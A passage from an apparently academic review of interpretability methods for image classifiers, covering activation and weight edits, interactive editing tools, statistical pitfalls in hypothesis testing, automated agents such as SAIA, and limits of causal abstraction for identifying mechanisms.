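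The edit changes the weights $W$ of a single layer. Let $k_{\text{snow}}$ be the layer's input at a snowy position and $v_{\text{road}}$ its output at the same position in the original photograph. The new weights $W'$ should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

$$W'k_{\text{snow}} = v_{\text{road}}, \qquad W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the snow inputs, $C$ summarises how inputs vary in general, and $\Lambda$ is the vector the procedure solves for. In a linear layer, the output for any input $k$ changes by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}d)\cdot k$, so it barely changes for inputs with little of the snow direction.

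Santurkar and colleagues then tested the edited network on real photographs of vehicles in snow. The error rate fell for several vehicle classes, although the edit had used only the police van. Ordinary retraining on the same example did not help. The result supports a shared snow feature, because an edit based on a police van should have done little for other vehicles if the network had a separate snow feature for each type.

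They also checked photographs where snow might be useful evidence, such as those of skis. Accuracy on 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow fell slightly, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. But because the edit replaced snow with road, the improvement could have come from removing misleading evidence or from restoring the road that usually accompanies vehicles. Mapping snow to a neutral surface would help separate these explanations.

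### Activations the network never produces

The main objection to changing activations is that the new ones may be unlike any that a real photograph would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all the activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1. If the analyst combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

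Grant and colleagues found such departures from natural activations when they applied three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, to language models. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the change, because the output stays the same. But an unnatural activation can also switch on parts of the network that normal inputs leave inactive, and these can produce the expected label through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

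The example network has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. It chooses class A when the outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B's activations into A's, the intervention adds the average difference between the classes.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
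| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The label changes to A in both cases, but in the first case the change works only through unit 3, which is never active for a natural example of either class. An analyst who recorded only labels or total scores would miss this, and both cases would seem to confirm that the difference between the classes controls the choice.

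The objection is strongest for tests that make large changes. Herdt and Otero Baguer moved activations from one class towards another by ten different amounts and kept the best result. This switched the label for 34.3% of the class pairs they tested on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 79.5% on the robust one. Some of these switches could depend on activations that no photograph produces. Suppressing a feature is usually a smaller change, but it can still create an unusual combination, such as a blue jay with every feature except its blue feathers.

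One remedy is to move the altered activation back to the nearest mixture of natural activations for the target class. In the example, this turns off unit 3, and the label no longer changes. But it also prevents the label change in the second case, which worked through a unit that class A normally uses. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here, the corrected activation lies halfway between the two natural ones for A, and the network does not assign it to A.

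Grant and colleagues propose a different remedy for methods that learn which directions to change. During learning, they penalize altered activations that differ from the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic test, the measured distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while interventions remained more than 99% accurate. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

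The researchers warn that smaller departures from natural activations lower the risk of hidden routes but do not eliminate it. They did not test image classifiers, so the size of the problem there is uncertain. Their advice to report how far the altered activations are from natural ones, and to repeat the intervention in different contexts, still applies. Listing any units that become active only after the change is also useful. Paste tests avoid part of the problem because every activation comes from an actual image, although an image of a whale with a baseball beside it is not typical.

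### Features that are active in the same places

An analyst can misjudge what a feature represents even when its activation is natural. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that two features can be active in the same parts of the same images and still represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. If two classes share one of these features, the analyst may not be able to tell which property the classes share from the photographs that activate it most.

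Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken a feature, then use a separate network, called a decoder, to turn the altered activations back into an image. In one example, the photographs that most activated a feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, so the feature could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented colour.

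To measure whether such images help, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it to predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. With bird photographs and features from DINOv3, a vision transformer, accuracy was 66.3% when the model saw only the examples that activated the feature most. Adding the examples that activated it least raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding the altered images as well raised it to 74.8%.

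The altered images improved accuracy over the other two kinds of evidence by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. The least active examples helped more, and analysts can collect them without a decoder.

The decoder also shows that these interventions are imprecise. Features of individual patches moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The researchers changed features of the extra token, which summarises the whole image, by adjusting many patch features together, and these moved as intended 87.0% of the time. An analyst therefore can't assume that strengthening "white tail" in the activations has the same effect as showing the network a whiter tail.

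The experiments by Gu and colleagues help identify a feature, but they do not measure its effect on the choice between two classes. An analyst could measure this by running the classifier on the decoded image. If the margin between the classes moves in the same direction as it did when the analyst changed the activations directly, the effect is less likely to come from an unnatural activation. If it moves the other way, either the decoder or the original intervention has changed something besides the feature.

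## Interactive tools and the errors an analyst can make

The fourth premise of the pixel argument is that a result holds beyond the chosen image. Interactive tools make this premise easy to check because a user can edit many photographs and see each new prediction within seconds. They also make it easy to keep searching until some photograph gives a striking result, which can mislead even a careful analyst.

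### Guess, edit, check, revise

Kirchler and colleagues describe the basic cycle, in which the user guesses which feature the classifier responds to, edits an image to change that feature, and reads the new prediction. If the prediction does not change as expected, the user revises the guess and tries again. In their face-editing tool, a generator builds each face in a series of layers, and the user can copy the style of a different reference face into any layer. The tool then sorts the edited faces by score.

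The choice of reference faces limits what the user can find. A user who tries only faces with heavier makeup, for example, will learn mainly about makeup. Kirchler and colleagues got the best results with references that differed from the original in the features they wanted to test, such as skin tone, but resembled it in other features, such as age.

One reason to keep a person in the cycle is that they can reject an edit that changed the wrong thing, such as the shape of the face. But a user who can already see the new score may reject edits more readily when it contradicts their guess. Judging the edits before looking at the scores is safer.

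### What three tools allow

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that runs in a web browser. The user paints over part of a photograph, an inpainting algorithm fills the area using the surrounding pixels, and a small network classifies the result almost immediately. The tool lists the top five classes before and after the edit.

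Some of the results are surprising. Removing a person from a photograph of a water bottle changed the predicted label to "concert". Painting sky over the masts of a few boats changed "dock" to "ocean liner". But a photograph of a baseball player kept its correct label without the ball, the glove or the base.

Each of these results comes from one photograph and has several possible explanations. The classifier may use masts to recognise docks, or a hull without a mast may look like part of a larger ship. The new patch of sky may also have affected the score. The classifier may ignore gloves, or it may use them but still recognise the baseball player from the uniform. A user can begin to tell these explanations apart by painting over other parts of the same photograph and repeating the edit on other docks and players. Cabrera and colleagues did not test whether users do this or reach correct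 conclusions.

LIMEcraft (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) builds on LIME and lets the user draw the regions by hand. LIME's automatic patches can combine parts of different objects, especially when one object partly covers another or the image is noisy. In LIMEcraft, the user outlines an object or uploads a mask, and the program divides the areas inside and outside the selected area separately. The user can also recolour, resize, rotate, move or remove the object and see how the class probabilities change.

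The main example is a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. The photograph shows a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole.

| Edit | Probability of "melanocytic nevus" | Most probable class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | Melanocytic nevus |
| Change the colour of the lesion | 0.2% at most | Benign keratosis (99.8%) |
| Enlarge the lesion | About 46% | Melanoma (52.9%) |
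| Remove hairs | 33.5% | Melanoma |

Hryniewska and colleagues conclude that removing the hairs did not drastically change the prediction, but the label changed from a harmless mole to a cancer, and the probability of the correct class fell by 21 percentage points. Another analyst could have cited the same numbers as evidence that the network relies on hair, and without a criterion chosen in advance, neither reading is clearly wrong.

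A final edit combined several changes, including a rotation and a new skin colour, and had a large effect. Hryniewska and colleagues suggest the model could be biased, but a combined edit cannot show which change was responsible. They advise having a specialist in the field decide whether an edit should change the diagnosis.

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) lets the user explore concepts rather than edit images. The system uses ACE to extract concepts from a convolutional network, and found 1,211 in 143 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. It then groups similar concepts into clusters and draws a line between two classes if they have concepts in the same cluster. Zebra and lionfish, for example, are linked by stripes.

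The system treats two concepts as similar if they are in the same cluster and as dissimilar otherwise. The user can change the number of clusters. Using fewer clusters groups more concepts together and produces more links, even though the network has not changed. An analyst who adjusts this setting until an expected link appears has therefore not tested whether the link exists.

Huang and colleagues tried the system with ten people who were not experts in deep learning, nine of them graduate students in computer science. After some training, the participants examined single classes, then pairs such as "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", and finally a group of seven vehicle classes. They described what they saw as they worked, explored freely for at least ten minutes, and rated the system. The sessions lasted 86 minutes on average.

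Participants generally found the system easy to use and had little trouble naming links, such as white fur for the two dogs. Some also noticed that ImageNet photographs labelled "tiger cat" show tigers, a labelling error that anyone can see. But some concepts made no sense to participants, and four people struggled to match concepts with parts of a photograph. Three found some results counterintuitive. One asked why the letters of "police" counted against the class "police van", which the system could not explain.

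The study shows that people can use the interface and describe the links it displays. It had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants could predict the network's behaviour, so it does not establish that they understood the classifier better afterwards.

### How well people predict an edit's effect

Asking people to predict what an edit will do before they see the result is a more demanding test of understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this test with InceptionV1 to study feature visualisations, which are images generated to activate one unit of the network as strongly as possible. Here a unit is a feature map averaged over all positions.

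Each question began with a photograph that strongly activated a unit. The researchers made two copies and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, one where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different reference images to help them work out what the unit responds to. Two of the researchers also answered the questions as experts.

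| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of the two | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key area | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs. People with no reference images were already right 60% of the time, probably because some squares covered something obviously important. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied pixels gave the right answer 63% of the time, without any information about the unit.

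These conditions were favourable, since the effects of the two squares differed as much as possible for squares of that size. An analyst who feels sure what a unit detects after looking at a feature visualisation should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often. However, unlike users of an interactive tool, the participants could not try their own edits. The study also concerned single units in one network, and accuracy varied greatly between units.

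People can also miss a bias that affects many predictions, so knowing which hypothesis to test can be harder than testing it. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 user study of a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. Its developers had deliberately trained it to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles in the left lane. Participants examined several images with the classifier's answers but did not identify the bias.

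### How free choice produces false findings

A classifier normally gives an image the same scores every time, so the effect of an edit on one photograph is not random measurement error. The element of chance is in which photographs the analyst tests. Suppose an edit raises the score of some photographs and lowers it for others, and the effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest effect among 20 photographs will be about 1.9 on average. An analyst who publishes only that photograph reports a real effect, but the average effect on other photographs will be zero.

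Significance tests are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a positive result when there is no real effect. But if an analyst runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one positive result is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An analyst can easily run 20 tests without noticing, because five regions, two baselines and two measures of the outcome (the class score and the margin, for example) make 20 combinations. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Tests on the same photographs are not independent, so the true chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

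An analyst can also raise a test's success rate by picking photographs where the edit works, redrawing a region after a disappointing result, or switching from grey to blur. Choosing the best corner and size for each patch raised the success rate of the Activation Atlas paste tests in the same way. An analyst can do this without being dishonest, because each choice can seem reasonable once the analyst has seen the result.

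An analyst can also find a false effect by choosing when to stop testing. Someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every new photograph and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 is practically certain to get one if the supply of photographs is unlimited, even when the edit has no effect on average.

### A protocol for testing a hypothesis

Free exploration is still a good way to come up with hypotheses, provided the analyst then tests them separately. Suppose the water bottle that became a concert suggests that the classifier treats people as evidence for "water bottle". A sound test could run as follows:

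1. **State the prediction and what would refute it.** Removing the person will lower the "water bottle" score more than removing an equally large piece of background, in at least 15 of 20 photographs. If it does so in fewer than 15, the analyst drops the claim.
2. **Fix the edit.** Choose the inpainting program and the rule for outlining people before looking at any scores.
3. **Use new images.** Draw the 20 photographs at random from a collection that shows bottles with people, and leave out the one that suggested the idea.
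4. **Include control edits.** The piece of background serves this purpose here, like the random regions in erasing experiments.
5. **Report all trials.** Include failed edits and excluded photographs, with the reason for each exclusion.
6. **Correct for repeated testing.** Count every hypothesis tested, including those that came to nothing.

If the person and the background were equally likely to have the larger effect, 15 or more successes out of 20 would occur by chance only 2.1% of the time. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 hypotheses, a 5% limit becomes 0.25% for each, and the analyst would need at least 17 successes out of 20.

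The correction makes real effects harder to detect. If removing the person truly has the larger effect in 75% of such photographs, the chance of reaching 15 successes is about 62%, but the chance of reaching 17 is only about 23%. The analyst can compensate by testing more photographs, which takes little work when the editing is automatic.

A positive result supports premise 4 for the population the analyst sampled. Twenty random photographs of bottles with people provide little evidence about bottles on an empty shelf, and none about whether people affect the score for "teapot".

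### Testing by betting

The protocol fixes the number of photographs in advance. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use a type of test that allows the analyst to stop at any time. It works like a game in which an imaginary gambler bets against the hypothesis that a concept is unimportant. The gambler's wealth starts at 1 and changes after each round:

$$K_0 = 1, \qquad K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\kappa_t)$$

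Here $v_t$ is the fraction of the wealth that the gambler bets and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The gambler must choose the bet before seeing the new data. If the concept is unimportant, the average payoff is zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the gambler cannot profit on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For a 5% error rate, the analyst can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

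The same idea would work for the water bottle. Each time, the gambler would bet half of their wealth that removing the person will have a larger effect than removing the background. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight wins in a row raise it to 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

Teneggi and Sulam leave each photograph unedited and record the network's output for a class and the strength of a concept in its activations. They then swap the concept strengths between two photographs. If the output and the concept are unrelated, the swapped pairs should look like the real ones. The gambler uses earlier photographs to predict how the real pairs will differ from the swapped ones, and profits if they differ that way.

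A second version of the test takes other concepts into account. For example, "stick" may be related to the output for "dog" only because sticks appear in photographs of dogs. Once the analyst knows how much "tail" and "paws" a photograph contains, "stick" may add no information. A third version applies the same kind of test to a single image.

Concepts can also be ranked by how quickly their tests reject, since the gambler's wealth usually grows faster when the relation is strong. Teneggi and Sulam saw this in their experiments but have not proved that it always holds. To test many concepts, they raise the threshold. With 20 concepts and a 5% limit, the first must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. This keeps the expected share of reported findings that are false below 5%, which is a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's.

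Betting solves the problem of when to stop, but not confounding. It tests only for statistical dependence, so it would still flag the cars in the earlier example of cars and bicycles. Accounting for other concepts helps only if the analyst has listed the right ones. Failure to reject is also weak evidence of independence. In one experiment on artificial data, a version of the test limited to linear patterns never detected a real relation, however strong it was.

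### Checking explanations by editing

GIFT, the system of Zablocki and colleagues, generates hypotheses automatically and tests them by editing images. It has four stages:

1. A program makes small, realistic changes to many images until the classifier changes its label.
2. A second model describes in words how each altered image differs from the original.
3. A language model looks for patterns in these descriptions and proposes explanations, such as "red objects lead to class 1".
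4. An image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The system then calculates the causal concept effect on the label.

The last stage is essential because the models in the second and third stages can produce false output. Before using the editor, the system also discards concepts that have little statistical relation to the labels. This check takes much less computation than running the editor.

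To measure GIFT's accuracy, Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on artificial scenes of simple objects, giving each classifier a hidden rule such as "contains a purple object". GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. The twelfth classifier's rule was "contains a red metal object", but GIFT listed "red object" and "metal object" separately, with effects of 42.9% and 11.6%. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 61.6%.

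A rule can have a modest effect even when the network does use it. "Contains a metal object" scored only 24.2% for one network that uses exactly this rule, presumably because many scenes still contain a metal object after the editor removes one. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the effect.

A classifier that labels photographs of faces as old or young shows why the editing stage matters. Neck wrinkles had one of the strongest statistical relations to "old", but editing them changed the label in the expected direction in only 3.5% of photographs. Editing glasses, which had a weaker statistical relation, changed the label as expected in 16.0% and in the opposite direction in 4.5%. Editing glasses together with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes raised the expected changes to 28.9%, which suggests that the evidence for age is spread over several features.

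GIFT also found the bias planted in the driving classifier, which people had missed. "Dense traffic in the left lane" had the second-largest effect, at 45%, after "dense traffic" at 51%. A language model asked to propose biases without seeing descriptions of altered images did not suggest the left lane. A person still has to recognise that the left-lane explanation is suspicious while the dense-traffic one is sensible. Because GIFT picks the highest-scoring explanations from a list of candidates, an analyst should confirm them on new images.

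*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) similarly uses features from a sparse autoencoder, and ranks them by how often editing them changes the real classifier's label. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, railway tracks ranked high, and editing that feature produced 40 confirmed label changes. Correcting the classifier to rely less on tracks raised its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, so the bias was real but accounted for only a small part of the classifier's behaviour.

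### Language models that run the experiments

An AI agent can carry out the whole cycle. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAIA, built on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent writes code that generates or edits images, runs them through the classifier and records the scores. It can also retrieve the real photographs with the highest scores.

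SAIA has to test each conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model describes ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and an image generator produces the images. If the scores do not differ enough, SAIA revises its hypothesis. In one example, it first concluded that a classifier detects teddy bears best in educational settings. Among the new images, those of children playing with the bears scored highest, so SAIA changed its explanation. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten.

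Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted biases. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when some property is absent, such as a beach behind a bird. GPT-4 then compared SAIA's descriptions of the biases with those from three simpler methods. When the biases were strong, SAIA had a consistent but modest advantage. GPT-4 judged its descriptions closer to the truth in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

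SAIA did much worse when a model had two interchangeable cues. Li and colleagues built five models that need both of two properties, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five that need only either one. These correspond to the min and max classifiers. SAIA found both properties in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five. A version that did not test its own conclusions never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one property that works, a mistake that human analysts can make too.

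SAIA also did worse on unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responds more to men than to women. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations limit the hypotheses it generates and may lead to confirmation bias. The check on new images also has a weakness. SAIA reports that CLIP recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds, but generated pictures of teachers in classrooms may differ from other pictures of teachers in more than the background. SAIA has the tools for a stricter test, which is to edit the background of the same picture.

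A full ten-round run of SAIA costs about three dollars, so an agent can test far more hypotheses than a person. Correcting for repeated testing is therefore more important, but it is also easier because the agent's log includes the failed experiments. If no hypothesis passes the check within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that matched the model best. An analyst should treat that answer as a hypothesis for a new test.

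Planted biases provide a known answer to check an agent's findings against. The alternative is to test whether the agent can reproduce what human researchers found, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that scores from this comparison can be misleading. The agent may have memorised the published analysis or picked up superficial cues, and the human explanation may be subjective or incomplete. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for examining a model's internals have not given agents clear gains, and that agents can also work entirely from a model's behaviour.

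## What pixel and concept tests show about mechanism

The conclusion of the pixel argument is that a model has a mechanism that uses property F. Even if an analyst avoids all the problems described so far by using a sound baseline, matched controls, separate edits for separate properties and a random sample of new photographs, the evidence is only a list of images and the scores the network gave them. More than one internal computation could have produced those scores.

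### Two networks that compute the same function

Take two tiny networks that each add two pixel values. Network P adds them in a hidden unit and outputs the result. Network Q keeps them in separate hidden units and adds them at the end:

$$P:\ h_1 = x_1 + x_2,\quad z = h_1 \qquad\qquad Q:\ h_1 = x_1,\ \ h_2 = x_2,\quad z = h_1 + h_2$$

For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the outputs are as follows.

| Experiment | Network P | Network Q |
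|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 |
| Erase $x_1$ | 3 | 3 |
| Erase $x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Erase both | 0 | 0 |
| Set $h_1$ to zero | 0 | 3 |

Networks P and Q agree in every row where the analyst changes only the pixels. They would also agree for any other image or baseline, because an erased image is still an input, and P and Q give the same output for every input. Blurring, inpainting, pasting in a baseball and editing a face with a generator also just produce new inputs, so the networks would agree on those too. The analyst can tell the networks apart only by changing something inside them, as in the last row.

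Dropping tokens from a vision transformer is a partial exception, because it changes the computation as well as the information available. Two transformers that give the same output for every complete image could still give different outputs when some tokens are missing.

Real classifiers with similar accuracy rarely compute exactly the same function, so pixel tests can often distinguish them. Kelly and colleagues found different sufficient sets in networks with similar accuracy. But networks can also produce identical answers through different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

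The researchers then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the running answer in each network. They copied a group's activations from one sequence into another and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly in more than 90% of cases. The smallest such group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An analyst could not have detected this difference from the networks' answers alone.

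### What pixel tests can rule out

Pixel tests can still refute many proposed mechanisms without anyone looking inside the network. Suppose someone claims that a network ignores $x_2$ and outputs $2.5x_1$. This fits the original image, since 2.5 × 2 = 5, but if it were true, erasing $x_2$ would leave the output at 5. The output falls to 2, so the claim is wrong. Likewise, if a classifier recognised wolves only by their outline, replacing the snow with grass would not change the score. A change in the score refutes that mechanism, provided the edit left the outline intact.

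Many practical questions also concern only behaviour. A hospital may want to know whether a coloured patch on the skin can change a diagnosis from "melanoma" to "healthy". If P and Q were two skin classifiers, they would give every patient the same diagnosis, so the hospital would have no medical reason to prefer one. Their internal differences would matter to an engineer who wanted to delete a hidden unit or edit the weights, because the same change could affect the two networks differently.

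Knowing a network's mechanisms can also help predict what it will do with untested images. Joshi and colleagues use this point to argue against a purely pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that success on a test task carries over to other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the test but fail elsewhere. They note that linear classifiers trained on activations often fail when the data change, even if they were very accurate at first.

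The reply is convincing when an analyst wants to extrapolate, but much less so when the analyst can draw a random sample from the images on which the classifier will be used. Ordinary statistics then support the prediction without any claim about mechanism.

### Which questions an experiment can answer

Joshi and colleagues call the quantity that would answer a research question the estimand. An estimand is identified if the available experiments, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. For P and Q, pixel tests identify the effect of erasing $x_1$, which is 2 in both networks. They don't identify the effect of setting $h_1$ to zero, which is 5 in P and 2 in Q. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because it isn't caused by a small sample.

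Explanations form an equivalence class when the available experiments cannot tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet shows the difference.

Testing a network's internals makes the classes smaller but does not always leave a single explanation. Suppose network R computes $h_1 = 2(x_1 + x_2)$ and outputs half of $h_1$. Setting $h_1$ to 0 makes both P and R output 0, so this experiment separates P from Q but not from R. Setting $h_1$ to 1 would separate P from R, because P would output 1 and R would output 0.5. An analyst may not care about this difference, because R is P with its hidden unit on a different scale. How small the class needs to be depends on the analyst's purpose.

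The three rungs of the causal ladder require different evidence. The table applies the scheme to a snow feature.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Associational: this layer contains information about snow | A linear classifier trained on the activations recognises snow in new photographs | Whether the class scores depend on that information |
| Interventional: weakening this direction lowers the "husky" score on average | The analyst weakens it in a sample of photographs and compares the result with a control | Whether there are other routes to the score, and whether the result holds for other kinds of photographs |
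| Counterfactual: this husky would have received another label without the snow feature | The analyst reruns the same photograph without the feature, with a stated rule for what stays fixed | Whether the same is true of any other photograph |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. An analyst can easily rerun an image classifier on an edited photograph, but it is harder to say what else would have been different. Without snow, the photograph might also have had darker light and visible paws, and the result depends on whether the analyst changes those too.

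Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims about the internals of models, drawn from 50 papers, with the evidence for them. Roughly half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the method supports. For example, a researcher might write that a component "encodes" a concept when the experiment showed only that changing the component affects the output. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results. They judged how strong a claim verbs such as "encodes" make by their usual meaning, so the figure counts possible overstatements, and some writers may have meant something weaker.

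### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions under which their causal conclusions would follow. They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and related methods, and one person coded them.

None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers supported a causal claim with a performance measure, such as how closely part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole, without saying why the measure would identify the cause. Three more did so with caveats. The two that kept performance measures separate from causal claims were both mainly about flaws in existing methods.

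Two coders in a larger audit of 30 papers again found no dedicated section. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a performance measure in place of an argument about identification, depending on how their frequent disagreements are resolved. Their agreement was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

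The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and could not have seen a section on assumptions in the main text. The finding that no paper had one therefore rests mostly on the ten papers in the smaller audit, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately and do not offer as an estimate for the whole field. Also, most of the papers they discuss are about language models.

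They propose that a paper making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. This proposal does not depend on the counts.

Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, for instance, involves at least three assumptions from their lists: the suppression removes all the information about blue feathers, it doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive, and the class score reflects what the analyst cares about. It also assumes that the autoencoder has found the network's own features and not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A concept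 link that depends on one autoencoder may therefore disappear with another.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most developed way to use experiments on a network's internals to support a claim about its mechanism. The analyst proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part.

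The usual check is an interchange intervention. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies one part's activation from the second run into the first, and compares the new output with the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the proposed algorithm computes a sum, $s = x_1 + x_2$, and outputs it. The original input is (2, 3) and the second input is (6, 1). Copying $s$ from the second run into the original run changes the algorithm's output from 5 to 7, so the matching change in the network should also make it output 7.

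| Part of the network copied | Output |
|---|---|
| P: $h_1$ | 7 |
| Q: $h_1$ | 9 |
| Q: $h_1 + h_2$, with $h_1 - h_2$ unchanged | 7 |

P passes the test. Q fails if the variable has to match a single unit, because copying $h_1$ gives 6 + 3 = 9. But Q passes if the analyst may match the variable to a direction in activation space, because its hidden units then become 3 and 4, which add up to 7. So even with complete access to the network, whether Q "computes the sum in its hidden layer" depends on which matches the analyst allows.

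In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how often such ambiguity arises in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

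The researchers tried two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several different places. When they instead looked first for a part of the network that computes XOR by itself and then for an interpretation of that part, they found many such parts and several valid interpretations of each. The experiments show that an explanation can score perfectly without being the only one that does. They used tiny networks trained on logical functions, so they don't show how many explanations fit a ResNet-50.

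Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants only to predict or control the network could accept any explanation that allows that, but understanding how the network works requires stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation.

The ambiguity becomes extreme when the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the mapping between activations and variables, an analyst can match a network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task, under five assumptions:

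1. The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
2. The activations in every layer still identify the input uniquely.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network's units can be grouped to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if the activations identify both inputs, a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and then produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself computes the answer, the match reveals nothing about the network. The assumption that activations identify the inputs may not hold for every image classifier, since convolutional networks shrink and average their activations and can give two different images the same activations.

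The experiments show that a computer can learn such mappings. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the recipient. With a complex mapping, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task to language models with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With linear mappings, accuracy came close to 100% only for a trained model.

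The complex mappings failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in the training examples for the mapping. An analyst who fits a mapping should therefore test it on new kinds of examples and repeat the fit on an untrained network. If the untrained network does as well as the trained one, the score does not show what training produced.

Restricting the mapping to straight directions, as concept vectors do, avoids the theorem but still allows some false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They add one unit that records whether the sentence's subject is male or female. No later layer reads this unit, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

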